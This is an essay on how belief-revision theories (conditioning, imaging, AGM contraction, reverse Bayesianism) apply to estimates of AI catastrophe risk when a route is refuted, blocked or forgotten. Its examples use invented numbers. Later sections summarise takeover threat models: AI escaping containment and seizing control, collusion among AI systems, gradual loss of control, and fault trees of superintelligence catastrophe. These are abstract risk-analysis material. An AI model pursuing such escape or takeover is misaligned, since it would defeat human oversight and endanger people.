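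Someone who takes credit for blocking a route can easily confuse these two figures. Suppose a company installs a filter that stops its model from helping with a takeover, and then sees that the model no longer helps. A refusal without the filter would have been some evidence that alignment is easy, but with the filter the company would see a refusal whether or not alignment is easy.

Huber's title also includes conditioning because imaging on "A does not happen" is equivalent to conditioning on a stronger claim, that somebody has made A false while the background conditions stayed the same. So a person who hears about the limit on the chips can still use conditioning, as long as she conditions on everything she has heard. But she may also have learned something about the background conditions. Perhaps only a cautious and well-organised world would adopt such a limit, in which case its adoption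 is good news about B and C as well. Pearl's interventions have no causes within the model, so to account for what the governments' decision tells her, she would have to add it to her model as another variable.

Blocking measures can also have side effects. Pearl criticises the assumption that an action changes only the condition it targets, because this ignores the chains of events that the action sets off. For example, if the limit on the chips drives development into secret military projects, it might cause a catastrophe in futures that would have been safe without it. The total could then rise above 0.50, which couldn't happen if the limit changed only A's probability. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) warns against using the "do" notation for both a mathematical operation and a real action, because this can obscure whether the action changes only one mechanism.

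### Competing causes of death

Demographers face the same problem when they estimate how many lives a cure would save. In a simplified example with invented numbers, 1,000 people are aged 60, half of them smokers, and only two diseases can kill them before 80. Heart disease kills 40% of the smokers and 10% of the non-smokers before they turn 70. Cancer then kills 40% of the remaining smokers and 10% of the remaining non-smokers before they turn 80.

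Heart disease kills 250 people, 200 of them smokers. Of the 750 who reach 70, cancer kills 120 smokers and 45 non-smokers, or 165 people. The risk of dying before 80 is therefore 41.5%.

Suppose an insurer learns that one of the 1,000, picked at random, will not die of heart disease. Her risk is then 165 out of 750, or 22%. This is conditioning, and the risk falls partly because the news makes it more likely that she is a non-smoker. A cure for heart disease would lower the risk less, because it wouldn't change who smokes. All 1,000 people would reach 70, and cancer would then kill 200 smokers and 50 non-smokers, so the risk would be 25%. Of the 250 people the cure saves, 85 (34%) would die of cancer before 80, compared with 22% of those who would have reached 70 anyway.

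A demographer who assumed that the people saved were at average risk would expect only 55 of them to die of cancer, and would credit the cure with saving 195 lives instead of 165. The usual calculations assume that the causes of death are independent, which is hard to test because nobody observes what would have killed a person who died of something else. Keyfitz (1977) derived a measure of how much a small reduction in any cause of death adds to life expectancy, but acknowledged that every such measure depends on this assumption. An estimate of how much a safeguard reduces total AI risk needs a similar assumption, but has much less data to support it.

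Keyfitz also considered a cure for cancer in the United States. Annual deaths would at first fall by the number of people then dying of cancer, but deaths from other causes would soon increase, and Keyfitz called the long-term effect relatively small. Since everybody dies eventually, r approaches 1 as the period gets longer. AI catastrophe is not inevitable in this way, but the period still matters. A person who estimates the risk over ten years can reasonably give a blocked takeover more credit for reducing the total risk than one who estimates it over a century, because the same causes have longer to produce another catastrophe in a century.

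He made two further points that apply to safeguards. First, people are much more likely to want to know the effect of preventing 1% of breast cancers than of preventing all of them, and the effect of preventing 1% is not simply a hundredth of the effect of preventing all. Second, eliminating several kinds of cancer together can have a different effect from the sum of the effects of eliminating each separately. In the three-route model, blocking one route lowers the total risk by 3 percentage points, blocking a second lowers it by another 7, and blocking the last removes the remaining 47.5. A safeguard that looks nearly worthless alone may therefore be valuable when combined with others.

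### Giving up an argument for a route

Sometimes a route loses probability although nobody has refuted or blocked it. Suppose she once gave A a credence of 0.05, then raised it to 0.15 after reading a supposed proof that capable AI systems seek power. Now somebody finds a mistake in the proof. The obvious choice is to go back to 0.05, because she can no longer justify 0.15, but the mistake is no reason to lower A to zero.

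Jeffrey's rule determines what should happen to the rest of her credences. Eva and Hartmann write it in the following form, where e is the new credence in E:

P₁(X) = P₀(X | E) × e + P₀(X | not E) × (1 − e)

Here E is the takeover and X is any catastrophe. A catastrophe is certain if there is a takeover and has probability 0.412 if there isn't. Her new total is therefore 1 × 0.05 + 0.412 × 0.95, or 0.441. This is 5.9 percentage points lower than before, compared with 8.8 if she had learned that A was false.

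The rule assumes that the argument affected only her credence in A. A proof that capable systems seek power might well have raised her credence in gradual loss of control too. Suppose it raised A and B from 0.05 to 0.15 each, and C, U and S kept their proportions. When she gives up the proof, A and B return to 0.05 each, and C, U and S share the remaining 0.90. S then rises to 0.643 and the total falls to 0.357, which is lower than the 0.412 she would reach by refuting A outright. So withdrawing an argument that supports several routes can reduce the total more than conclusively refuting one of them.

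She may find it hard to know what credence to go back to. She may have forgotten what she thought before she read the proof, or never have considered the question until then. She may also have learned other things since. If an experiment has shown AI systems seeking power, for example, she should ask what her credence would be given the experiment but not the proof, and that could be higher than 0.05.

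Imaging is better suited to blocked routes than to weakened arguments, because its counterpart to Jeffrey's rule handles uncertain evidence badly. Eva and Hartmann require that if somebody becomes more confident in the premises of a valid argument, their confidence in the conclusion should not fall. Jeffrey's rule meets this requirement, but the imaging counterpart can violate it. If a person raises her credence in the premises "P, and if P then Q" from 0.5 to 0.6, her credence in Q may fall from 0.9 to 0.76, depending on which worlds count as most similar. Eva and Hartmann prove that no way of splitting the probability avoids this problem in every case.

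### Contraction in the AGM theory

AGM, a theory named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985, covers how to give up a belief without accepting its opposite. According to the 2012 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the theory treats a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that also contains everything that follows from them. Contraction removes a sentence from this set, expansion adds one, and revision adds one while removing whatever contradicts it.

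Suppose someone fully believes there will be a takeover. If he learns that there will not be one, he has to revise his beliefs in two steps. He first gives up his belief in a takeover, which is called contraction, and then adds the belief that none will happen. If he learns only that his argument for a takeover was bad, he stops after the contraction and has no belief either way.

Contraction, or giving up a belief, usually requires a choice about which other beliefs to give up with it. If someone believes that a certain proof is sound, and that there will be a takeover if it is sound, he can't stop believing in the takeover and keep both of these beliefs. Under the theory, he takes the largest subsets of his beliefs that do not imply a takeover, selects the best of them, and keeps only the beliefs that all the selected subsets share. He can choose by ranking beliefs by how useful they are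 in inquiry, which Gärdenfors called their epistemic entrenchment, and giving up the least entrenched.

The most disputed requirement in the theory is the recovery postulate, under which a person who gives up a belief and later adds it back regains all of her original beliefs. This seems right for someone who believes she has a dollar in her pocket, loses the belief and then regains it. But the encyclopedia gives a counterexample in which a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her the book is a novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Then a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. By the recovery postulate, she should again believe in both the son and the daughter, although her only source for them was the novel.

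Something similar can happen with probabilities. Suppose a report raised her credence in A from 0.05 to 0.15 and persuaded her that most takeovers would involve biological weapons, so that 0.12 of the 0.15 is on takeovers of that kind. She then finds that the report is worthless. If she uses Jeffrey's rule to return her credence in A as a whole to 0.05, her credence in takeovers with biological weapons drops to 0.04 and her credence in other takeovers to 0.01. She still considers takeovers with biological weapons four times as likely as the others, although only the report supported that ratio. To undo the report's effect, she would need to reset her credence in each kind of takeover separately.

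Abandoning recovery has proved difficult. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied an alternative, severe withdrawal, which does without recovery but can make someone lose one belief when giving up an unrelated one. If a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, severe withdrawal makes at least one of these beliefs impossible to give up without losing the other. In 2012 the encyclopedia still listed as an open issue finding a plausible contraction without recovery for sets of beliefs that contain all their consequences.

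### From full belief to estimates of risk

AGM applies poorly to somebody with a credence of 0.15 in a takeover, because she doesn't believe that there will be one. Under its vacuity postulate, contracting by a sentence she doesn't believe changes nothing, so contracting by "there will be a takeover" can't represent a drop from 0.15 to 0.05. If she had fully believed "the proof is sound", she could contract by that, but AGM would not give her a new probability for a takeover.

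The theory also assumes that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Such a person would already have noticed that the proof was invalid. The encyclopedia mentions Isaac Levi's defence that the set represents what a person is committed to believing, not what she actually believes. That makes the assumption more reasonable, but it doesn't help describe someone who changes her mind because she found a logical mistake. Ordinary probability theory has much the same problem, which is one reason she had to supply the 0.05 herself.

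Gärdenfors extended contraction to probabilities by treating a full belief as one with probability 1. *Imagining Probabilistic Belief Change as Imaging (Technical Report)* (2017) cites his 1988 book for the view that adding a belief amounts to conditioning on it. So if contraction satisfies recovery, conditioning on the abandoned belief must restore the original credences. The contracted credences are therefore a mixture of the original credences and those the person would have after accepting that the belief is false.

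Suppose a man is certain of a sudden takeover, but would put the risk from all other routes at 0.412 if he came to accept that A was false. If he gives up his certainty and keeps a weight of w on his original view, his total risk is w + 0.412(1 − w). With w at 0.15, it is 0.50, and with w at 0.05, it is 0.441, as under Jeffrey's rule. The requirement of recovery determines neither w nor the 0.412. His original credences can't supply the 0.412 either, because he gave every future without a takeover a probability of zero, and conditioning on such a future is undefined.

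Straccia and Casini's *Belief Change based on Knowledge Measures* (2024), a more recent attempt to connect AGM with probability, leaves the same gap. They assign probabilities to possible worlds and choose the change in beliefs that carries the least surprise, and they show that every AGM operation can be represented this way. But their method fixes the probabilities at the start and changes only the set of accepted sentences. They leave beliefs about probabilities, such as "the risk of a takeover is 15%", for future work.

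## When a route drops out of consideration

Finding a mistake in a proof gives someone a reason to change her mind, but people also lose sight of possibilities for no reason. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, imagines somebody who is choosing between Surinamese, Indonesian and Italian food and has forgotten a good Mexican restaurant near his home. He once assumed that the pandemic had bankrupted it and never checked, and tonight it doesn't cross his mind.

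The government office that left gradual loss of control out of its new risk register was in a similar position. To keep the numbers comparable, suppose the office starts with the running example's credences and its staff forget sudden takeover (A) instead.

Forgetting A is different from giving it a credence of zero. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that a person who assigns zero to an event is certain it will not happen and would happily bet all her wealth on that. A person who is unaware of the event has no opinion on whether it will happen. Conditioning cannot revive a route at zero, but a forgotten possibility can come back as soon as somebody mentions it. Schipper (2026) illustrates this with an invented disease in *Awareness and AGM Belief Revision*. A patient who is told "you suffer from cuppacupitis or you do not" learns nothing about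 his health, but he is now aware of cuppacupitis. Similarly, a visitor who asks the office whether its register covers an AI takeover makes the office aware of that possibility without offering any evidence.

Theories of awareness growth describe people who come to consider new possibilities. Reversing such a theory gives a candidate rule for forgetting a possibility, but the reversed rule may be a bad one even if the original is good.

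### Reverse Bayesianism

Conditioning cannot add a new possibility, because the old credences already sum to 1. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) propose a rule for adding one. In their framework, each possible state of the world specifies the consequence of every action, so two actions and two consequences give four states, and a third consequence raises the number to nine. One of their examples of a new consequence is syphilis, which Europeans had not known before they reached the New World. A route to AI catastrophe that nobody had imagined would also be a new consequence.

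Under their rule, new states take probability from the old ones in proportion, so the ratio between any two old states X and Y stays the same:

P₁(X) / P₁(Y) = P₀(X) / P₀(Y)

Suppose a second office has never heard of AI takeover (A). It gives 0.176 to gradual loss of control (B), 0.118 each to misuse (C) and unlisted routes (U), and 0.588 to no catastrophe (S). The staff then learn about takeover and decide to give it 0.15. They multiply each old credence by 0.85, which produces the credences in the running example and raises the total risk from 0.412 to 0.50. The staff have to choose the credence for A themselves, because the rule only determines how the other credences shrink to make room for it.

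Reversing the same steps lowers the first office's estimate from 0.50 to 0.412. Its staff drop A and divide the remaining probabilities by 0.85, as they would if they conditioned on "not A".

Karni and Vierø mention a reversal of this kind, but theirs concerns refutation. They also cover people who discover a link between an action and a consequence that they had thought impossible. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and did not realise that the mosquitoes breeding there spread yellow fever. Learning of such a link gives a positive probability to states that previously had none. Karni and Vierø note that the process also works in reverse: when people find that a supposed link does not exist, its probability goes to the remaining states in proportion, which is ordinary Bayesian updating. The person who has learned that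 a takeover is impossible can still imagine one, and she has evidence for moving to 0.412. The forgetful office has no such evidence, so applying the reversal to it is a further inference that needs its own defence.

### Deleting, merging and transferring

The office could end up with at least three different sets of credences after forgetting A.

| Entry | Before | A deleted | All routes merged | A passed to the catch-all |
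|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sudden takeover | 0.15 | – | – | – |
| B: gradual loss of control | 0.15 | 0.176 | – | 0.15 |
| C: deliberate misuse | 0.10 | 0.118 | – | 0.10 |
| U: unlisted route | 0.10 | 0.118 | – | 0.25 |
| AI catastrophe, undivided | – | – | 0.50 | – |
| S: no AI catastrophe | 0.50 | 0.588 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total risk | 0.50 | 0.412 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The obvious objection to deletion is that it lowers the estimate although nobody has learned anything. A bookmaker who knows the staff's memory is failing can profit from this without knowing anything about AI. He sells them a $50 bet that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, which is a fair price when their total is 0.50. Once they have forgotten A, he buys it back at their new fair price of $41.18. They lose $8.82 whether or not there is a catastrophe. Forgetting is more a misfortune than a form of irrationality, so the loss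 doesn't prove that the staff reasoned badly. But it does show that their price changed for a reason unrelated to the risk of catastrophe.

Deletion can also raise the estimate. Suppose S consists of two equally likely kinds of safe future, one in which companies solve the technical problems and one in which governments slow AI down. If the staff forget the second kind and delete its 0.25, the estimated total risk rises to 0.50 / 0.75, or 0.667. Under deletion, then, the office's estimate depends on whether its staff forget catastrophes or safe futures.

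Merging and transfer both avoid this, but merging loses the breakdown by route. The office is left with a single credence of 0.50 in an AI catastrophe, so it cannot tell whether to spend money on gradual loss of control or on misuse, and it has no entry to update if researchers refute B. After a transfer, the office would respond to that refutation exactly as a person who had never forgotten A would, and both would arrive at a total of 0.35 / 0.85, or 0.412. An office that had deleted A would arrive at 0.20 / 0.70, or 0.286.

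Transfer doesn't protect the office from every consequence of forgetting. Evidence of a limit on self-improvement should lower the office's total, but the staff no longer connect self-improvement with catastrophe, so they stay at 0.50. An office that had deleted A would already be at 0.412, which happens to be the right answer given that evidence. If one AI system instead began to pull ahead of its rivals, neither office would know to worry.

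In practice an office might do something worse than any of these by adding up the routes on its register and treating whatever is left over as "no catastrophe". Its total would then be 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.35. This moves all of A's probability to S, counting the forgotten takeovers as safe futures. Experiments such as those with pruned fault trees can test how people revise their estimates when a branch is missing from a list.

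### Adding a possibility or splitting one

Whether forgetting should resemble deletion depends partly on what kind of growth in awareness it undoes. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two kinds in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, using a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. At first you consider only whether the film will be French or German, and whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. If you then realize that the language might be easy or difficult, you split possibilities you already had, which is a refinement. If you realize that the film might be a drama, you add a possibility you had left out, which is an expansion.

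Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, quotes the philosopher Richard Bradley's 2017 rules for the two kinds. In a refinement, every old claim keeps its credence, which the person divides among the new, more detailed claims. In an expansion, the old claims lose some probability but keep the same ratios to one another. Bradley stated these rules for growth, and reversing them gives two different answers for the office. Forgetting A undoes the split and leaves the total at 0.50 if A was a refinement of "AI catastrophe", but returns the total to 0.412 if A was an expansion.

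Steele and Stefánsson deny that rationality always requires people to keep the ratios. As Mahtani reports it, their version of the rule applies to two old claims only when the new possibilities are "evidentially irrelevant" to the comparison between them. The new possibilities are irrelevant if both claims are incompatible with them, or if supposing that one of them is true would leave the ratio unchanged. For example, somebody might realize for the first time that AI systems could copy themselves onto other computers. If supposing that they do would make gradual loss of control more likely relative to misuse, the restricted rule no longer requires the ratio of B to C to stay the same.

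Mahtani argues that even this restriction fails, but she starts with a case where it works. You are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear singing from the shower. You give a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Since you know of no other tenant, you also give 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". Then you realise that a second tenant might live there.

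Unrestricted reverse Bayesianism makes it impossible to take this idea seriously. "Bob" and "a tenant" had equal credences, so they must remain equal. But the other tenant is also a tenant and isn't Bob, so his credence must be zero. Applying the rule only to claims that exclude each other doesn't help. The landlord and "a tenant" would have to stay at 0.5 each, and Bob would have to stay equal to the landlord, which again leaves nothing for the other tenant. Under Steele and Stefánsson's restriction, the landlord and Bob must stay equal, because neither can be the other tenant, but "a tenant" can rise. You can then give each of the three people a credence of 1/3.

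In Mahtani's next example, a fair ten pence coin is about to land, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You therefore give heads, tails and "lion" a credence of 0.5 each. You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The restricted rule again keeps the credences in heads and "lion" equal, since neither is compatible with Stonehenge. If Stonehenge gets any credence, the credence in heads must then fall below 0.5, even though the coin is still fair. Mahtani concludes that the right answer depends on the dispositional attitudes people already had towards possibilities they were not yet aware of. Steele and Stefánsson did not design their account for such cases, which are expansions in one respect and refinements in another.

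The coin example shows the problem with deletion even more clearly when someone forgets a possibility. Suppose you assign 0.5 to heads, 0.4 to the lion and 0.1 to Stonehenge, and then forget about Stonehenge. Deleting it raises the probability of heads to 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.556. Nobody should become more confident of heads because they have forgotten a picture that might be on the other side. Deletion looks more natural in the flat example. If you forget the other tenant and have no "somebody else" on your list, you can reasonably go back to 0.5 each for Bob and the landlord.

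These reversals are inferences from Mahtani's examples, which concern growth, but they suggest a useful test for a risk estimate, which is to check what it is based on. The credence in tails rests on the fairness of the coin, so it doesn't depend on anyone's list of engravings. The credence in "a tenant" came from counting the people who might be in the shower. If the office's 0.50 has a basis like the coin's fairness, such as a general view of how societies cope with powerful technologies, forgetting A doesn't weaken its support. If the staff reached 0.50 by adding up separate estimates, forgetting A removes part of its basis. They would then find 0.50 harder to defend, but they would still have no evidence for a lower figure.

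### What "other" refers to

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies to Mahtani by separating two stages that the ratio rule treats as one. In the first, awareness revision, a person works out which claims in her new picture correspond to which claims in the old one. In the second, belief extension, she assigns credences. Reverse Bayesianism belongs to the second stage, and Roussos argues that it can handle cases like Mahtani's once the correspondences are set. His model lets people choose the correspondences, but he recommends choosing conservatively, by keeping any earlier reasoning about the structure of the possibilities that the change does not affect.

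Applying this to forgetting reveals a mistake in the table's deletion column. The office's old entry U meant "a catastrophe by some route other than A, B or C". Once A is off the list, "unlisted route" means "a catastrophe by some route other than B or C", which includes a takeover. Despite its unchanged label, the new entry corresponds to the old "A or U", which had a credence of 0.25. If the staff match the entries by meaning, the old credences are 0.15 for B, 0.10 for C, 0.25 for the new catch-all and 0.50 for S. These already sum to 1, so keeping their ratios changes nothing and the total risk stays at 0.50. This application to forgetting is an inference from Roussos's proposal.

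Steele and Stefánsson's restriction gives a compatible result. B, C and S are all incompatible with a takeover, so they should keep their ratios of 15 to 10 to 50. The catch-all is not incompatible with one, so the restriction leaves it free. If its new credence is u, the remaining 1 − u goes to B, C and S. A third of that goes to B and C, which gives

Total risk = u + (1 − u) / 3

At u = 0.118, the total is 0.412, the same as after deletion. At u = 0.25, it is 0.50, the same as after a transfer. If the new register has no "other" entry, u is 0 and the total falls to 0.333. All three keep the ratios among B, C and S, so reverse Bayesianism gives no basis for choosing between them. They differ only in how much probability the office reserves for routes it cannot name.

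### The dispute over the catch-all

de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends a view of growth that would settle the matter. Her example is a wrapped book. The recipient thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories. Many philosophers would say that becoming aware of short stories adds a possibility. De Canson argues that even this is a split. Since novels and poems don't cover every book, the recipient's beliefs already include a third claim, "something else", which she can now divide into "short stories" and "something else still". Growing awareness is in every case a matter of telling apart possibilities that one had previously lumped together.

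If de Canson is right about growth, it is natural to treat forgetting as the reverse, where people stop telling possibilities apart. If they stop distinguishing a takeover from other unlisted routes, A's 0.15 goes back into the catch-all and u becomes 0.25. If they only stop distinguishing a sudden takeover from a gradual loss of control, those two merge into a single entry with a credence of 0.30. The total stays at 0.50 in both cases because every remaining claim keeps its old credence.

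An urn example in Schipper (2025) follows the same pattern. Half the balls drawn are red, a quarter are blue, and the observer expects a new colour with probability 1/4. When a green ball turns up, she divides that 1/4 between green and colours she still hasn't seen, and leaves the probabilities of red and blue unchanged. Schipper notes that this is stronger than what Karni and Vierø require, which is only that red and blue keep their ratio. If she later forgot about green, undoing the split would restore the original probabilities.

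All this assumes that the office can have a sensible credence in "some other route". De Canson quotes several philosophers who think nobody can. Wesley Salmon wrote in 1990 of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all, and Bradley asked what basis we could have for assigning it a probability, given that we know nothing about it.

De Canson replies that people can know a good deal about a claim without being able to state its content. If the book is from a friend who loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect something other than a novel or poems. A physicist who knows how many successful theories have later failed has some reason to expect the same of the current ones. Evidence about a well-defined theory can also be hard to interpret, so refusing to assign a credence whenever doing so is difficult would rule out credences in many ordinary claims. Like the physicist,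 an office whose earlier registers each missed a danger that later proved serious has evidence about how much probability to reserve for unlisted routes.

These replies are persuasive against the claim that catch-alls are always hopeless, but they help less when a route has been forgotten. The staff had reasons for the 0.15 they gave to takeovers. After a transfer, their successors find 0.25 next to "unlisted route", more than for any named route, and nobody can tell them why. They may well decide it is too high and cut it. The office could prevent this by recording how it arrived at the number, but a note that mentioned takeovers would also remind them of A.

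Other philosophers would leave the catch-all without a definite credence. De Canson attributes this proposal to Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, who would also let people assign it no credence at all and state their opinions only relative to the theories they are considering. Romanovskiy prefers a version of their approach for anyone who wants a catch-all, but argues that both existing arguments for always including one fail.

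If the office follows this advice, it has no single number for the total risk. It can only report the risk on the assumption that one of the listed possibilities is true. With A on the list, that risk is 0.40 / 0.90, or 0.444, and without A it is 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.333. The second figure is lower, but it isn't comparable with the first because it is calculated on the assumption that there will be no takeover. If the office published the two figures a few years apart, it would be wrong to say that the risk of an AI catastrophe had fallen.

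### Losing one route while discovering another

The same research can refute one route and reveal a new one. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) extends the original theory to cover such discoveries. In its example, an injured athlete is considering a painkiller. He is sure that without it he will be fit next year but not next month, and thinks that with it he has an even chance of being fit next month. He then learns that the drug is highly addictive. This adds a consequence he had not considered, that he may never compete again, and rules out being fit next month if he takes the drug. Only states that were possible both before and after the discovery have to keep the same ratios of probability. The athlete has just one such state, so the rule does not constrain its probability.

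Suppose researchers refute A and, in the same project, discover that many equally capable AI systems could collude against people. If the office treats collusion as a new possibility, B, C, U and S keep their ratios of 15 to 10 to 10 to 50, and collusion gets whatever credence the staff think it deserves. If that credence is 0.15, the total risk returns to exactly 0.50, and if it is 0.25, the total rises to about 0.56.

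But if the office already had a catch-all for unlisted routes, collusion was part of it. Refuting A raises U from 0.10 to 0.118, and the discovery splits that 0.118 between collusion and the remaining unlisted routes, so the total is 0.412. Thinking of another scenario isn't enough to justify returning to 0.50. The staff would also have to argue that the discovery is evidence that unlisted routes are more probable than they had thought. That can be a good argument, particularly if collusion looks easy, but a critic is entitled to ask for it.

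Karni and colleagues also consider making the change in two steps, first adding the new possibilities and then ruling out the old ones by Bayes' rule. The final credences can be the same, but decisions made between the steps may differ. An athlete who has heard that the drug might end his career, but has not yet realised that it also rules out competing next month, may still take it. Similarly, an office that has added collusion but not yet accounted for the refutation of A would temporarily report too high a total.

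In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) generalizes the two steps into a rule called extended Bayesianism. Suppose a patient has one of three diseases, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that the third disease has two variants and that his tests exclude one of them. He had never heard of the variants, so he cannot condition his original credences on this news. He first extends them, perhaps giving each variant 1/8, and then conditions, which leaves the three diseases at 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which there is nothing to condition on.

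For the person who fears a takeover, the corresponding news might be that takeovers come in two forms, by self-improvement and by gradually acquiring resources, and that self-improvement won't work. If she gives each form half of the 0.15, her total after the news is 0.425 / 0.925, or 0.459. The rule doesn't determine the split, so it allows any total from 0.412 to 0.50, depending on how much of the 0.15 she assigns to self-improvement. Piermont shows that when the news concerns a dimension that cuts across everything she had considered, the rule requires only that whatever had zero probability keeps it.

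In Piermont's framework, people only become aware of more possibilities. Because the set of all possibilities is fixed, keeping every ratio also means keeping every old credence. Applied in reverse, to forgetting, his version of reverse Bayesianism would therefore leave the office at 0.50, whereas the version for expansions leaves it at 0.412. Two reverse Bayesians can disagree about what forgetting should do because they disagree about whether the possibilities existed before anyone thought of them.

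In a 2025 note, Schipper questions whether the old ratios deserve so much trust. He asks why a person should stand by probabilities that she based on a list that turned out to be incomplete. He imagines someone with two candidate sets of credences who acts on whichever she considers more likely to be right. She might have 90% confidence that two claims are equally probable, and 10% that one of them is twice as probable as the other. She then becomes aware of a new distinction. There may be ten ways to extend her favoured view to cover it, each with 9% confidence, but only one way to extend the alternative, which keeps its 10%. The alternative is now the most probable single view, so she switches to it and appears to have abandoned her old ratio. This happens only because she picks one view. If she averaged over all of them, her credence in the likelier claim would be about 0.52 both before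 and after.

Schipper's 2026 paper adds awareness to the AGM theory of belief revision. In this theory, a person who becomes aware of something keeps everything she knew, but not necessarily everything she believed, since beliefs can be false. For example, someone who has heard of only one disease that causes chest pain may be convinced that it is causing hers. When she hears of another, she realises that her conclusion was premature. Under the paper's conditions on awareness revision, a person who receives information stays aware of everything she was aware of before and becomes aware of whatever the information mentions. Her awareness therefore never shrinks, so the theory has no operation for forgetting. Schipper also describes Brian Hill's 2010 paper *Awareness Dynamics*, which separates pure changes of awareness from those that come with a change in knowledge.

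In the chest pain example, a doctor who forgets the second disease may become certain of the first even though the symptoms haven't changed. Similarly, an office that has forgotten sudden takeovers may treat an AI system's unexplained purchases of computing power as a sign of gradual loss of control or of misuse, and choose its precautions accordingly, even if it still estimates the total risk at 0.50.

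## AI risk modelled as many separate routes

How much ruling out one route lowers the total risk depends partly on what else could cause a catastrophe in the same futures. In a disjunctive model, any one of several events is enough to cause a catastrophe, while in a conjunctive model, several conditions must all hold. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes both as simplifications, because a disaster might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone.

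Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe by five independent routes, each open with a probability of 0.2. As in the earlier three-route model, an open route leads to a catastrophe unless another route causes one first. The chance that all five are closed is 0.8⁵, or 0.33, so the total risk is 0.67. Removing one route lowers the total to 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59. This reduction of 0.08 is smaller than the route's probability of 0.2 because in 59% of the cases where the route was open, at least one of the other four was open too. Since the routes are independent, the reduction here is the same whether researchers refute the route or governments block it.

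| Routes | Total risk | Total without the likeliest route |
|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.2 each | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Ten at 0.2 each | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| One at 0.6, four at 0.05 each | 0.67 | 0.19 |

Ruling out one route can lower the total risk a lot even when the list of routes is long. The last row still has five routes and a total of 0.67, but most of that risk comes from one route. The figures also assume that the routes are independent. When routes share a cause, the reason one was ruled out can matter more than how many are left, as the example of hard and easy alignment showed.

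### Lists of scenarios

Sotala's book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* describes different ways AI could go wrong, any one of which could lead to disaster. In a 2018 summary, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala observes that most discussion had assumed a single story, in which a research group builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-like abilities, and the AGI then becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Concentrating on this story makes people overlook others. It also invites critics to point out, correctly, that many details of such a specific scenario could be wrong.

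Sotala instead builds scenarios from a table by picking one option for each question, such as how an AI system gains autonomy. The system might become powerful through an intelligence explosion, in which it repeatedly improves itself. It might also have a single dangerous skill, such as cyberwarfare, or gain power gradually as people hand over decisions. It might escape from its developers, or they might release it because of competition or because they trust it. The options for the system's level of advantage, the source of its capability, its way of gaining autonomy and the number of AI systems allow 2 × 9 × 9 × 2 = 324 combinations, though some would make little sense.

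Only one of Sotala's four worked examples, the "classic takeover", involves an intelligence explosion. If researchers showed that such an explosion is impossible, the other three would remain: a gradual takeover, a series of attacks by weaker AI systems, and a company that follows its AI adviser and becomes too powerful to stop as a result.

But a scenario needs an answer to every question in the table, so evidence that AI systems cannot gain autonomy by any means would rule out all 324 combinations. Sotala does not calculate a total risk by treating the combinations as independent, and doing so would be a mistake. If each of the 324 had an independent 1% chance of happening, a catastrophe would be 96% likely, and splitting "cyberwarfare" into attacks on banks and attacks on power grids would raise that figure without any new evidence.

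### Fault trees

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use a fault tree, a diagram with which engineers trace a failure back to combinations of causes. Theirs covers catastrophes in which an AI system improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people and then seizes control. Six conditions must all hold:

- such a takeoff is possible
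- somebody builds the "seed" AI that starts it
- containment fails
- human attempts to make the system's goals safe fail
- the system doesn't make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely

Further down, the tree branches into alternatives. For example, a seed AI could have a new design or emulate a whole human brain, and Barrett and Baum add a catch-all for anything else. Emulation requires people to scan a brain, translate the scan into digital form and run the result. If any of these steps proves impossible, that rules out emulation but not the other routes.

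How much a refutation lowers the risk depends on which part of the tree it rules out. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose there are three independent ways to build a seed AI, each with a 0.5 probability of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.875. Suppose also that each of the other five conditions has a probability of 0.8, given that the ones before it hold. The risk is then 0.875 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.29. Ruling out one way to build a seed AI lowers it to about 0.25, while ruling out takeoff, one of the five conditions, lowers it to zero. The risks from misuse and gradual loss of control would remain, because the tree doesn't cover them.

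It isn't always clear whether an entry is an alternative or a condition. Barrett and Baum distinguish goal-safety measures that developers build in before launch from those they take during takeoff. They label the link between them "AND/OR?" because they do not know whether both sets must fail or one failure is enough. If each set fails independently with probability 0.5, the chance of unsafe goals is 0.25 if both must fail and 0.75 if one failure is enough. Perfecting the pre-launch measures would reduce that chance to zero if both must fail, but only to 0.5 if one failure is enough.

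Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, describe autonomous misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment as routes to AI catastrophe, and write a schematic score for each. They decline to combine the scores into a total. Their combining function is only a placeholder, because a real one would have to account for overlap and dependence between the routes. Capability, access to the outside world and weak safeguards appear in all four scores, so better safeguards could reduce the risk from every route. Multiplying the four scores as if they were independent would miss this.

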